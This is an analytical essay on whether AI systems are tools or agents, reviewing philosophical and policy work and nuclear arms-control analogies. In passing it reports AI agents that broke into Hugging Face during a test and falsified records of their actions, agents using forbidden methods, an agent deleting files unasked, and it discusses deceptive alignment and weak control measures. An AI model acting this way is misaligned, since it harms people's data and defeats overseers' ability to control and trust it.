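Harari told *The Daily Show* that AI "is not a tool, it is an agent". In *AI is not an agent* (2025), Anoush Margaryan, a professor at Copenhagen Business School, calls this view erroneous but increasingly dominant. She holds that an agent acts with forethought, intentionality, self-reactiveness (regulating one's own conduct while acting) and self-reflexivity (examining one's own thoughts and aims), and that machines currently lack these capacities. She also rejects the idea that people and AI systems "collaborate", because collaborators need a similar capacity for intentional action or moral responsibility. In her view, Harari's framing takes agency away from individuals and in practice gives it to whoever designs and controls the machines.

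Her four conditions can be read in two ways. Forethought, for example, could mean making a plan and following it, or consciously imagining the future. Some AI systems have forethought in the first sense. The clerk's AI agent produced a short plan before it deleted anything, and adjusted its next command to the results of the last. Nobody has shown that AI systems have it in the second sense. Margaryan seems to intend the second reading, since she calls her account of agency humanist. She also writes that AI *should* remain firmly under human control, a recommendation about how to build and use it that would be unnecessary for a simple tool such as a hammer.

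In *Mind the Gap* (2026), Marcel Osmond, a legal researcher at Queen Mary University of London, and Thomas Jego, who works at a French engineering school, survey how eleven legal, policy and industry frameworks describe AI agents. They find that many use the vocabulary of human thought. The European Data Protection Supervisor, for example, warns that an agent might "autonomously determine new uses for personal data". Osmond and Jego object that a language model only predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word), so a regulator who tries to govern its reasoning is trying to govern something that doesn't exist. If an agent reads personal data it didn't need, they blame the developer who failed to restrict its access. They argue that regulators should inspect what engineers can audit, such as the standing instructions in the prompt and the list of tools the software may use.

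When an AI agent appears to learn, the model's weights usually stay fixed, and the surrounding software just adds stored text to the prompt. The government of New South Wales describes agents as learning continuously, and a regulator who took that literally might demand a new certificate whenever a system "evolved".

But Osmond and Jego also rely on the language of goals, since their own definition describes a system that "pursues defined goals" and plans. They call an agent's individual steps inherently unforeseeable, yet hold that the prompt, the permissions and the code strictly bound its behaviour. Both can be true if the bounds are wide, since permission to use a command line covers a vast number of commands that no developer has thought about. A prompt, however, doesn't bound behaviour the way a permission does. OpenAI told its agents that they would fail if they used any method except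 the specified flaw, and many used other methods anyway. Osmond and Jego make the same point about prompts when they dismiss as "advanced prompt engineering" a proposal for AI agents that would check their own actions against a treaty.

### Dennett's chess computer

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, asks how someone playing against a chess computer could predict its moves. She could trace the electricity through its circuits (the physical stance) or work through its program (the design stance), but by 1971 the best chess computers were too complex for either method, even for their own designers. Her best hope was to treat the computer as a rational agent. She would assume that it had certain information and the goal of winning, then work out the most rational move. Dennett called this the intentional stance, and Orseau and colleagues turned it into a formal test.

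Dennett thought it misplaced to ask whether a chess computer *really* had beliefs and desires. Its opponent will make the same predictions whether she speaks of its beliefs or of its "information-store". She may also refuse to adopt the intentional stance, "and accept its checkmates". Dennett added that the stance works whether or not the computer is conscious or belongs to the community of moral agents. But its predictions are precarious, because they fail wherever the machine's design falls short of rational.

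This weakens the objection that a language model only predicts tokens. It does predict tokens, just as a chess computer is a set of switches. Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* reproduces a passage in which Dennett imagines Martians who can predict everything people do from physics alone. He argues that if they never saw people as having beliefs and aims, they would miss objective patterns in human behaviour. An engineer who could calculate every token the Hugging Face agents produced might likewise fail to notice that thousands of different commands served one goal.

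But if the stance can be applied to anything, applying it may not be very informative. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett proposes a "unity condition" for when talk of a goal is justified. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many sights and smells. Talk of a goal captures what these have in common, which a purely physiological account would miss. A thermostat has only one switch and one trigger, so talk of a goal adds nothing to the mechanical account.

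*An Agent or a Tool?* (2025), which defends the tool view, sets a similar standard. It accepts that people can describe AI as an agent, but holds that this must also be the *better* description, especially when human agents are involved. The chatbot that the fraudster uses to write to pensioners doesn't meet this standard, because his plan explains the letters. The agents that broke into Hugging Face probably do, since no human plan included the break-in.

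### Acting without understanding

In *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* (2023), the philosopher Luciano Floridi argues that language models do not think, reason or understand, yet are a new kind of agent. He says people have separated the ability to act successfully from the need to be intelligent. A sea wave also changes things, but it can't learn to change them differently, whereas training can improve what a model does. Floridi's evidence that the models lack intelligence included ChatGPT's failure to name "Laura's mother's only daughter", though he noted at the time that such errors were soon corrected. His claim about agency does not depend on these errors. If acting well doesn't require understanding, a model may answer every riddle, and do much else, without understanding anything.

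However, a system that is an agent in Floridi's sense may or may not have goals. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) points out that the criteria he published with J. W. Sanders in 2004 (interactivity, autonomy and adaptability) do not include goal-directedness. *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency* finds his usage too broad and would call something an agent only if things can be "up to" it.

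Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, keeps the vocabulary of beliefs and desires but applies it to a character the chatbot plays. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) compares a chatbot to an improvising actor, using the game of 20 questions as an example. A chatbot that claims to have thought of an object has usually not settled on one, and only gives answers that fit its earlier ones. If the player asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it may name a different object that fits equally well. On this account, a chatbot that pleads for its life is playing a character who wants to live, but no one behind the character wants anything.

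The three researchers did not find this very reassuring. They wrote that a chatbot acts, but not "for itself". Once it can send email or reach a bank account, the difference between acting for itself and playing a character who does "starts to look a little moot". Someone tricked into sending real money won't be much comforted to learn that the swindler was only a role. The researchers were writing mainly about base models, which are trained only to predict text, and they thought it unclear how well the account fits models with further training, such as those used in today's AI agents.

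Shanahan (2024) later made his view more precise in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*. He calls a bare language model, which only assigns probabilities to the next token, "completely passive", and says that speaking of its beliefs is misleading. The word "belief" originally applies to creatures that find something out and change what they do. A person asked whether a pot is full can go over and look, which a simple chatbot cannot do. Shanahan thinks the word needs fewer caveats as a system gains vision, web access or the ability to run code. The clerk's agent could at least list the files on the disk before choosing what to delete.

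### Agency by degrees

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, avoid drawing a line between agents and everything else. They name four characteristics that increase a system's agency, particularly in combination:

- underspecification: people give it a goal without saying how to reach it
- directness of impact: it affects the world without a human in between
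- goal-directedness: it acts as if designed to achieve a particular measurable objective
- long-term planning: its decisions depend on one another over time.

Someone writing a literature review with a search engine has to choose the queries, read the papers and take notes. A system that needs only the topic and does the rest has more agency than the search engine. Many factory robots run for long periods without an operator but have no agency in this sense, because they do only what their makers intended within the factory. *Understanding Artificial Agency* (Dung, 2025) proposes a similar profile that also includes the ability to act for reasons.

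Osmond and Jego argue that the important change comes when a developer connects a model to tools in a loop. Since a system either has this loop or doesn't, they reject the idea that autonomy comes in degrees. They are right that the loop matters more than how advanced the model is, but systems with the loop still differ enormously. One may look up a train time and stop, while another may run for days with command-line access.

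Chan and colleagues agree with critics who say that talk of AI agency can hide human decisions and human labour. But they argue against ruling out agency in AI systems from the start, because people who do so will never recognise when they are giving up their own. For example, a firm might let an AI system draft payments for an employee to approve, then let it send small payments itself, and later raise the limit. At every stage the manager can truthfully say that the system has no mind. Yet by the end no employee decides who gets paid, and calling the system a tool gives nobody a reason to notice.

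### A guard on a saw

The disagreement about minds matters for some conclusions from past technologies and not for others. One conclusion about prevention comes from factory safety:

> A guard between a saw blade and the operator's hand prevents injuries.
> An AI agent, like a saw, is a machine that can do damage.
> Therefore, a barrier between an AI agent and whatever it could damage will prevent the damage.

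The guard works because the saw does not look for another way to reach the hand. The analogy depends on this fact about the saw's behaviour. Ants will find a way round a barrier to reach sugar, whether or not they reflect on their aims. A rope keeps a museum visitor away from the paintings, despite his rich mental life, because he isn't trying to get past it.

So even if Margaryan is right about everything that machines lack, the argument from the saw fails if the agent tries other routes. Dennett's stance helps people predict such attempts, and Chan and colleagues' characteristics indicate where to expect them, since a system with a goal and no fixed method has more routes to try. Floridi's account shows only that such a system need not understand what it is doing. The argument also fails if the model is playing a role, because a model playing a determined burglar will still look for another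 way in. Osmond and Jego's remedy of tighter permissions remains a good one, but an engineer deciding which permissions to remove has to ask what the agent would do without them, and to answer she will probably have to think about its goal.

Blame, by contrast, requires a certain kind of mind. Nobody blames a gun for a murder, because a gun can't understand that killing is wrong or hold back for that reason. Having a goal would not change this. A fox that gets into a henhouse has a goal, but the farmer doesn't think it did anything immoral. The conclusion that nobody should blame an AI system for harm therefore depends on the system lacking this kind of mind, and it can hold even if the system pursues goals very effectively.

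Margaryan's conditions are relevant here because the ability to examine one's own aims is plausibly part of what makes a person blameworthy. One of OpenAI's agents refused to join the attack on Hugging Face because it judged the activity malicious. This could show some grasp of right and wrong, or, on the role-play account, the model could have been playing a conscientious character. Either would be enough for preventing the attack, but the difference could decide whether the agents that did join deserve blame.

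A user's blame for harm done by a machine depends on whether he chose the harm or should have foreseen it, as with deterrence in the clerk's case. The machine's lack of a mind settles neither question, so the user isn't necessarily to blame just because the machine isn't.

Harari and Margaryan both assume that agency depends on thinking, which obscures these distinctions. Harari argues that machines are agents if they can think, while Margaryan argues that they are tools because they lack the capacities of human thought. But an argument about barriers depends only on how machines behave, which researchers can test without settling what thinking is.

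### What goal-directed behaviour leaves open

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) uses the term "functional agency" for the ability to adapt that Kenton and colleagues test for, and contrasts it with phenomenal agency, which involves conscious experience. A system can meet the functional standard without feeling anything, and Chan and colleagues state that their paper is not about consciousness or moral agency. The claim that an AI system is conscious or deserves blame needs further evidence.

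Legal personhood doesn't follow from functional agency either. Companies are legal persons although they have no minds of their own, and the law of Aristotle's Athens treated enslaved people as property although they plainly had minds and aims. Legislatures and courts grant legal personhood for purposes such as owning property and being sued, so the fear of giving machines rights is not a good reason to reject evidence that they behave in goal-directed ways.

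### Does talk of agency let companies off?

In *Agents Without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle (2025) draw on anthropology and sociology to argue that agency emerges from social interactions and is not a property located in an individual. They also object that companies may have an incentive to convince the public that their models are agentic, because blame can then move from the company or its developers to an opaque neural network.

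This is a good reason to be suspicious of a company that uses the word, but it doesn't show that the company's description is false. A company could benefit from saying its product finds ways around obstacles, and the product could in fact do so.

The description does not excuse the firm either. Chan and colleagues compare AI systems with employees, who are agents in the fullest sense. An employer can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm, and the employee's ability to make his own decisions is why the employer should have checked his record. Similarly, a company that knows its AI agent may look for other routes to its goal has more reason to test it, restrict its access and monitor it. Unlike an employee, an AI system probably cannot share the blame, which would leave all of it with people.

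Calling AI a tool can also shift blame. The slogan about guns and people directs attention to the person who fired and away from the company that made and sold the gun. An AI company could similarly blame the clerk for typing the instruction and not mention that its software ran the delete command without asking him.

How much the word "agent" misleads the public is partly an empirical question. Chan and colleagues cite a survey about fictional AI robots in which respondents typically did not treat the robots as moral agents and tended to hold the developers responsible. People may react differently to a real accident, especially after a company's lawyers have described it. An accident report can reduce the risk of misleading them by including the human decisions as well as the machine's behaviour. In the clerk's case, it would record that the AI agent deleted the folder, that the company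 had given it permission to delete files, and that nobody had set the software to ask first.

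## Which conclusions drawn from tools and infrastructure need passivity?

The best-known case for treating AI as a tool is *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They call AI "normal" because they think patterns from earlier technologies should hold for it unless specific evidence suggests otherwise. A normal technology can still be important, and they count electricity and the internet as examples. They also call AI "a tool that we can and should remain in control of", which both describes AI and recommends how to treat it.

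In a 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they say that their economic and safety arguments overlap so little that a reader can coherently accept one set and not the other. A reader can also accept some conclusions within each set and not others, because each conclusion needs its own fact of analogy, in Norton's term. Only some of these facts include a part of passivity.

| Conclusion | Fact that would warrant it | Parts of passivity in that fact |
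|---|---|---|
| Adoption is slow | Large gains come only after organisations change how they work, which takes years | None, unless the system could make the changes itself |
| Benefits need complementary investment | The technology is worth more alongside things that do not come with it, such as training | None |
| Rules should target uses and not the technology | Harm comes only through a use that somebody chose | Inertness, goal-lessness |
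| Operators' skill determines safety | The operator can foresee what the machine will do and correct it in time | Inertness, predictability, non-resistance |
| A faulty system can be withdrawn | The fault shows before it does great harm, and the system stops when people switch it off | Predictability, non-resistance |

### Factories that bought dynamos

The electricity comparison relies on work by the economic historian Paul David. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, electric dynamos did little for American productivity. Factory owners who installed them saw no great gain until they redesigned the whole building around the production line, reorganised the work, gave workers more freedom, and changed how they hired and trained them.

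Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades for similar reasons. They cite a study that found 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. The study estimated the resulting gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. At both ends of the range, the gain is a quarter of the share of hours, so an hour of work with AI produced about as much as 75 minutes without it.

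These conclusions about slow adoption and public investment don't require AI to be passive. A brilliant engineer has goals of her own, surprises her manager and can refuse an order, but the firm that hires her may still wait years for the full benefit, because her colleagues have to change how they work before they can use her ideas. She will also do better with good data and training, which are among the complements that Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to pay for. They also want public funding for AI literacy and a more reliable electricity grid, and expect private firms to spend too little on goods that benefit everyone.

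*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) disputes the conclusion that adoption will be slow. It comes from the AI Futures Project, which also published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon far surpasses people. The paper argues that the most aggressive adopters determine how fast AI spreads, and cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without a decision by their hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor's guide cites an American Medical Association survey in which about 12 per cent of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before. The two figures probably count different things, but a chatbot could be equally passive whether it spread quickly or slowly.

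Another objection does concern passivity, because a dynamo could not redesign the factory. *AI 2027* predicts that AI systems will improve themselves and then help remove other obstacles, for instance by influencing officials to cut red tape. If an AI system could plan and carry out a firm's reorganisation, the firm would not have to wait for its managers to work out what to do. The system would have to pursue a goal for months with little direction, so the conclusion does assume that AI will remain too passive to do this. The journalist Thompson (2026) makes a related point in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, that cars changed the world but did not turn themselves into fighter jets.

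Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many of the obstacles lie outside the AI system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. They concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI does learn to improve itself. As of May 2026, the economic figures supported their view. Thompson notes that American growth was average, unemployment was below 5 per cent, and the number and pay of radiologists, whose jobs had looked vulnerable, were still rising. These figures are good evidence about adoption, but they are almost no evidence about whether people can control the systems.

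### Print, markets and bureaucracies

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) argues that large models should be compared with print, markets and bureaucracies, not electricity. All three let people use what many others know. A price, for example, lets a buyer respond to a shortage she has never heard of. A large model compresses a vast amount of human writing into a form people can use, so someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants.

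They conclude from this that AI will need new institutions to temper its effects. Print acquired editors, peer review and libel law, and markets acquired deposit insurance and the SEC, but only after long efforts by people inside and outside each trade. This conclusion rests on the fact that many people rely on a summary that leaves things out, often without knowing what is missing. Central banks did so before 2008, when they reduced the economy to a few variables and paid little attention to the housing market. A summary can mislead people whether or not its source is passive. Markets and bureaucracies are not very passive themselves. A market keeps working when any one trader leaves, and it regularly surprises the professionals who follow it.

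However, some of the institutions do need one part of passivity. An editor can stop a false article because the text has no effect until somebody prints it and somebody else reads it. A user can likewise read and reject a chatbot's answer. But when software runs a model's output as a command, nobody can edit it first unless a developer has built in a pause, such as the approval setting that the clerk's company had left switched off.

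Farrell and colleagues also conclude that the debate about AI should turn away from agents. This conclusion depends on a stronger premise, that large models affect the world only through the people who read and use their output. They wrote in March 2025 that the models "simply sample and generate text and images", and they treated agent-like systems as a separate and mostly future question. Developers have since connected the same kind of model to tools and let it run for hours. Even if the model inside such an agent only generates text and images, the agent as a whole pursues a goal. This makes their case for ignoring agents much weaker, though it doesn't affect their case for new institutions.

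### Regulating uses

Narayanan and Kapoor think regulators are right to concentrate on how people use AI and largely leave its development alone, apart from requiring transparency. They illustrate this with phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks an employee into giving away a password. The criminal might use AI to search social media for likely victims and write each one a personal message. Neither step is harmful in itself, and a model asked for a persuasive email has no information about whether it is for marketing or fraud. They conclude that the main defences should be outside the model, in email filters, safer browsers and staff training.

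This is a good argument about criminals, who choose the harm, but it is harder to extend to harm that no user chose. Narayanan and Kapoor's guide says that risks arise when companies deploy AI, not when they develop it. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in a test, and most of them ran on a model that OpenAI never planned to release. A law that covered only deployed products would not have applied to them. If the test counts as a use, then a rule about uses would also cover much of development, and little would remain of the distinction between the two.

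The defences do not depend on passivity, because a well-secured server keeps out an intruder whatever the intruder is. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that these defences evolved against human attackers, who have goals and look for other ways in. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same measures to protect against misaligned AI. The history of computer security therefore supports strengthening the targets of an attack, but it does not show that governments can leave AI development alone.

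In 2026 they replied to Thompson in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. Thompson had accepted their economic argument but thought AI's risks might justify stopping companies from selling some products, because those risks can surprise even the developers. This objection concerns predictability, since a legislature can't prohibit a harmful use nobody has thought of.

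Narayanan and Kapoor argue for resilience, the capacity of a society to withstand and recover from harm wherever it comes from. When worms began to spread through the internet, software companies improved their browsers and operating systems, issued fixes faster and paid people to report flaws, while governments left access to computers unrestricted. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the change was painful and that teenagers brought down leading websites. They exclude attacks from their argument that adoption is slow, because an attacker does not have to wait for an organisation to change. They estimate that freely available models are only months behind the best ones, so restrictions would provide only a short delay.

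Resilience prepares for unpredictable attacks better than a list of banned uses does, because people can repair a weak system without knowing who will attack it. But building resilience takes time, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the American government has been slow to invest in it. A few months' delay helps a hospital more if it uses the time to fix its computers.

### Chainsaws and their operators

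Software engineers often compare AI agents with power tools. In *Agents are power tools*, an essay for GitHub's research group, de Halleux complains that people give agents personalities and describe them as teammates. He prefers to think of an agent as a chainsaw, which is fast, powerful and dangerous in careless hands. He likens an agent that a team runs within fixed constraints to the stationary saw in a timber mill. When people and several such systems pass work along, he compares them to a production line. He concludes that safety comes from safeguards, supervision and the design of the whole process.

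A chainsaw is largely safe with a skilled operator, but it does not follow that an AI agent is too. A logger controls the saw continuously with her hands, and the chain stops soon after she releases the trigger. An instructor can list the circumstances in which the saw kicks back, so the logger can learn to avoid them.

Someone who starts an AI agent has fewer chances to use his skill, because he may never see most of the choices it makes. A more experienced clerk might have kept a backup of the customer records, which would have helped a lot. But he could not have felt the command going wrong, as a logger feels her saw catch. The people who ran the agents in the Hugging Face incident worked at OpenAI, and probably few people knew more about operating such systems. Better isolation and closer attention to the agents' messages would probably have helped more than extra skill in writing prompts.

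That supports de Halleux's emphasis on process. His comparison with the mill is weaker. He says that a machine tool "executes reliably within those parameters" once people have set them, but a fixed saw stays on its track because the track physically holds it and the saw has no goal that another path would serve. A prompt does not constrain an agent in this way, so a team that wants the mill's reliability has to enforce its constraints with software the agent cannot change.

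### Switching off a faulty system

Narayanan and Kapoor imagine sending a robot to a shop to fetch paperclips "as quickly as possible". If it took this literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it. They argue that organisations give a system important work only after it has done well at less important work, so a system without common sense would fail long before it could cause a catastrophe.

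This assumes that good behaviour in small tasks predicts good behaviour in large ones. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves describe a case where testing misled people. Epic sold hospitals a program for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in Epic's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so the test data effectively included part of the answer.

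The sepsis program had no goal that could have led it to mislead the testers. A system with such a goal might behave well during tests because doing so gets it deployed, which is called deceptive alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that researchers have already seen some deception in leading models. They call it "a mere engineering problem", though an important one, and note that investigators can examine a model's internal workings and use other AI systems to help detect it. But these methods require testers to look for deception deliberately, which they never had to do with a chainsaw.

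Even after people find a fault in a system, someone has to want to switch it off. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. The AI Futures Project points out that the company took it down only briefly, and that millions of people kept asking it for facts. Grok stayed in use because its owner wanted it running, not because it resisted being switched off. A passive technology can also be impossible to withdraw. No city could give up electricity today, and a developer who has published a model cannot delete the copies on other people's computers.

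On the other side, Narayanan and Kapoor cite self-driving cars. Cruise put cars on the road more aggressively than its rival Waymo and had a worse safety record. It lost its licence, and its owner decided to close it. That worked because a regulator could tie the harm to a product and had the power to stop it. The same two conditions would help with AI agents only if their behaviour in front of the regulator was a fair guide to their behaviour elsewhere.

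### Control without alignment

Training an AI system to behave as people intend is known as alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can keep control without solving it. They do not want to leave safety to the system's own judgment, and they do not want a person to approve every action either, since people who approve everything soon stop checking. Between these extremes they list many other methods:

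- audits before and during use
- monitoring that alerts a person when a system behaves unexpectedly
- fail-safes, which put a malfunctioning system into a safe state
- circuit breakers, like those that stock exchanges adopted after the Flash Crash
- least privilege, which gives a system access only to what its task requires
- actions that people can reverse.

They expect more and more human work to consist of this kind of control, and expect businesses to pay for it because badly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes. Their later guide says control without alignment doesn't "even seem particularly hard".

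The stock exchanges' circuit breakers worked on programs that did not adapt to them, but the principle of least privilege comes from computer security, where the people being restricted may be dishonest and clever. A bank, for example, limits what each clerk can access because it does not assume that clerks are passive. The account as a whole therefore depends less on passivity than the word "tool" suggests.

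This conclusion depends more on another assumption, that AI systems will not become much more capable than people who have AI to help them. AI 2027 rejects this assumption. It agrees that such controls can work on weaker systems, but expects them to fail as systems become increasingly superhuman. Least privilege protects a bank from an ordinary clerk, but might not protect it from someone who understood its computers far better than the staff who set the permissions.

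*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, 2025) reports that both sides consider alignment unsolved and agree that tests often fail to detect misaligned systems. Both therefore recommend treating every AI system as possibly misaligned and giving no current system autonomous control of data centres, nuclear weapons or government decisions. Anyone who follows this advice has stopped assuming, for safety purposes, that AI systems are passive, because a passive tool such as a hammer doesn't need to be checked for misalignment.

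The two sides also agreed that AI would "mostly function as a tool" until the arrival of strong AGI, meaning systems that can do virtually everything people can, at least as well as the best of them. Until then, they expected AI to be unable to operate autonomously for long periods. Evidence from 2026 has made this hard to maintain. Writing in *AI as Normal Technology* in May, Kapoor, Narayanan and three co-authors examined Google's claim that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. They objected that the prompt was many thousands of lines long, that the agents appeared to have cheated in an earlier run, and that Google had released neither the code nor the records of the run. Even so, they said the experiment added to "mounting evidence" that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods with little or no help.

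The Hugging Face incident two months later does not settle whether control without alignment can work. Narayanan and Kapoor can argue that OpenAI had missed warnings and that ordinary controls worked once people applied them. The incident is also compatible with AI 2027, since these agents may still have been weak enough for ordinary controls to work.

### Checking one conclusion at a time

Anyone can test a comparison with a past technology in four steps:

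1. Name the conclusion exactly, including which harm or benefit it is about.
2. Write down the fact that makes it true of the older technology and would make it true of AI.
3. Check that fact in the particular AI system, where people will use it.
4. Keep or drop that conclusion alone, and start again for the next one.

A fuse limits the damage a faulty appliance can do. A manager might infer that a spending limit will limit the damage an AI agent can do, but it can prevent only overspending. The fuse works because all the appliance's current passes through it. Likewise, the spending limit works only if all the money the agent can spend passes through the account with the limit.

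To check this, the manager lists every account and payment card the agent could reach. She then has someone block the main account in a trial and watch whether the agent tries another. If the bank enforces the limit and the agent can't reach any other money, she can keep the conclusion, whatever goals the agent has. If her own card details are saved in the browser it uses, she should drop the conclusion until she has removed them. Either way, she needs a separate safeguard for the customer records, because the agent can delete them without spending money.

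## Do nuclear arms-control comparisons assume that states decide on use?

Arguments about AI and the economy often compare AI to electricity, while those about catastrophe and international security mainly compare it to nuclear weapons. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear case.

The comparison usually assumes that a nuclear weapon does nothing until a government decides to use it. Harari relied on this when he said that a human decided to bomb Hiroshima. Some nuclear controls work by influencing that decision. Others limit access to uranium and plutonium, and would work equally well if the weapons could go off without an order.

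### What the proposals borrow

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes peaceful nuclear technology and inspects nuclear sites. *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence* (Stewart, 2023) explains that the agency's safeguards give countries confidence that nobody is diverting the inspected material to weapons. *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023) reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, have suggested a similar agency for AI.

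The Baruch Plan went much further. In 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international body should control nuclear raw materials and have a monopoly on all dangerous activities involving nuclear technology. The United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were in place. The Soviet Union rejected the plan. According to one study that Hatz reviews, it saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Another study also cites secrecy, domestic politics and growing hostility between the two countries. Some researchers have nevertheless revived the idea of international control for AI.

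Other proposals leave AI under national control and restrict its inputs. They treat advanced computer chips as the equivalent of fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. O'Keefe's 2024 proposal, "Chips for Peace", is named after President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme. Member countries would regulate the most advanced AI at home, share the benefits widely, and withhold essential inputs from countries that did not join.

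In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. Under MAIM, countries would threaten to sabotage any rival's project that seemed close to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* gives the possible methods as cyberattacks on data centres and even physical strikes on them or their power supply.

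AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* objects to comparing AI with nuclear weapons because AI is useful across the whole economy, and because the comparison leads people to expect too much from attempts to stop models from spreading. Other critics point out that software is hard to detect, that private companies do much of the research, and that experts disagree about the risks. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even where the two cases differ, because it can provide a vocabulary, make ambitious ideas respectable, or show that a policy that worked for nuclear weapons would fail for AI.

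She seems right about that, but anyone who wants to set up an inspection agency needs the policy to work for AI as well. The differences the critics list do not settle whether it would, because the critics do not say which step of the policy each difference would cause to fail. They also leave out the difference between a weapon that is used only when someone orders it and a system that may act without an order.

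### Counting uranium and counting chips

Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium without knowing who might order its use. A country can't build a bomb without enough fissile material, and producing that material takes large, specialised plants. If inspectors can account for all of it, the country has no secret bomb that could be used, whether on a president's order or through a technician's carelessness.

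The corresponding fact about AI would be that training a very capable model takes large numbers of advanced chips, which few factories can make. Hendrycks and Khoja argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that the data centres housing these chips are too big and give off too much heat to hide easily underground. If so, a limit on chips would also limit how many such models a country could train, whether or not the models obeyed orders.

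Counting is harder to apply to AI for a different reason. Natural uranium is about 0.7 per cent uranium-235. Most power reactors use fuel with 3 to 5 per cent, and weapons usually need about 90 per cent, so an inspector can learn a good deal about what the material is for by measuring it. A chip training a dangerous model looks the same as one forecasting the weather. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that independent experts can check, and that no comparable method can detect harmful behaviour in an AI system before it happens.

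Even so, the nuclear experience may help. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) finds that nuclear and AI inspections both have to protect secrets, detect well-funded cheating, and track dual-use equipment across a whole country. It also predicts that governments will accept less intrusive inspections for an AI treaty than for a nuclear one, at least while AI security is a low priority for them.

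If AI inspectors relied on a data centre's own software to record what its chips had been doing, an AI agent with enough access could alter the record. The agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified some records of their own actions. Nuclear inspectors don't face this problem, because plutonium can't alter records. So whether a technology is passive matters a little even here, though seals and instruments that the agent can't reach would deal with much of the problem. Counting chips also wouldn't show where a finished model is running, since someone could copy it to chips that inspectors had already approved for another purpose.

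### A threat with nobody to threaten

Deterrence has to change somebody's mind. An illustrative example, with invented numbers, shows how much it loses when nobody decides on the attack.

Suppose a government would gain a benefit *B* by using a weapon. A rival threatens to retaliate, which would cost the government *C*, and the government thinks the rival would carry out the threat with probability *p*. It refrains if

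*pC* > *B*

With *p* = 0.3, *C* = 100 and *B* = 10, the state's expected cost of 30 exceeds the benefit of 10, so it refrains. It would still refrain if it put the chance of retaliation at only 11 per cent.

Now replace the weapon with an AI system that, once deployed, will attack unbidden with probability *q* = 0.1. The threat can't discourage the attack, because no official chooses it. It bears only on the earlier choice to deploy the system, where the expected cost is

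*qpC* = 0.1 × 0.3 × 100 = 3

The government will deploy the system whenever it expects a benefit of more than 3. If the benefit is 10, the government deploys it, and there is a one-in-ten chance of an attack that nobody ordered. Certain retaliation would raise the expected cost only to 10, which does not exceed the benefit.

The threat does give the government a reason to be careful. If its engineers can halve *q* to 0.05, the expected cost falls to 1.5, so the government should be willing to spend up to 1.5 on their work. But deployment is then worthwhile for any benefit above 1.5, and the government may deploy systems it would previously have kept in the laboratory. Hatz describes a 2022 model by Stafford and colleagues in which spending on safety can similarly increase the overall risk, because it encourages countries to deploy less mature systems sooner.

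In practice, *p* would probably fall too, because a rival that believes an attack was an accident may decide not to retaliate. Governments that attack on purpose would then have a good reason to blame their software.

Assurances have a related weakness. Deterrence requires a government to believe that its rival will leave it alone if it refrains. A leader who controls all her country's weapons can promise this. If she has deployed a system whose behaviour she can't foresee, she can make promises only about her own orders, and the other side still has to worry about what the system might do.

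A hotline's usefulness also depends on what the person at the other end controls. The United States and the Soviet Union set one up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, so that their leaders could explain their actions and ask about each other's. If an AI agent has attacked a power station, the leader who answers may be able to say truthfully that she didn't order it, which could prevent a war if the caller believes her. But the caller also wants the attack to stop, and the leader can promise that only if her engineers know how to stop it.

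### Deterring the project

A government decides whether to start a large AI project, so part of the comparison holds when a threat is aimed at the project. If rivals would find the project and punish the government with probability 0.3, and the punishment would mean a loss of 100, the expected loss is again 30, so a project worth 10 isn't worth starting. *q* no longer enters the calculation because the punishment doesn't depend on what the system does.

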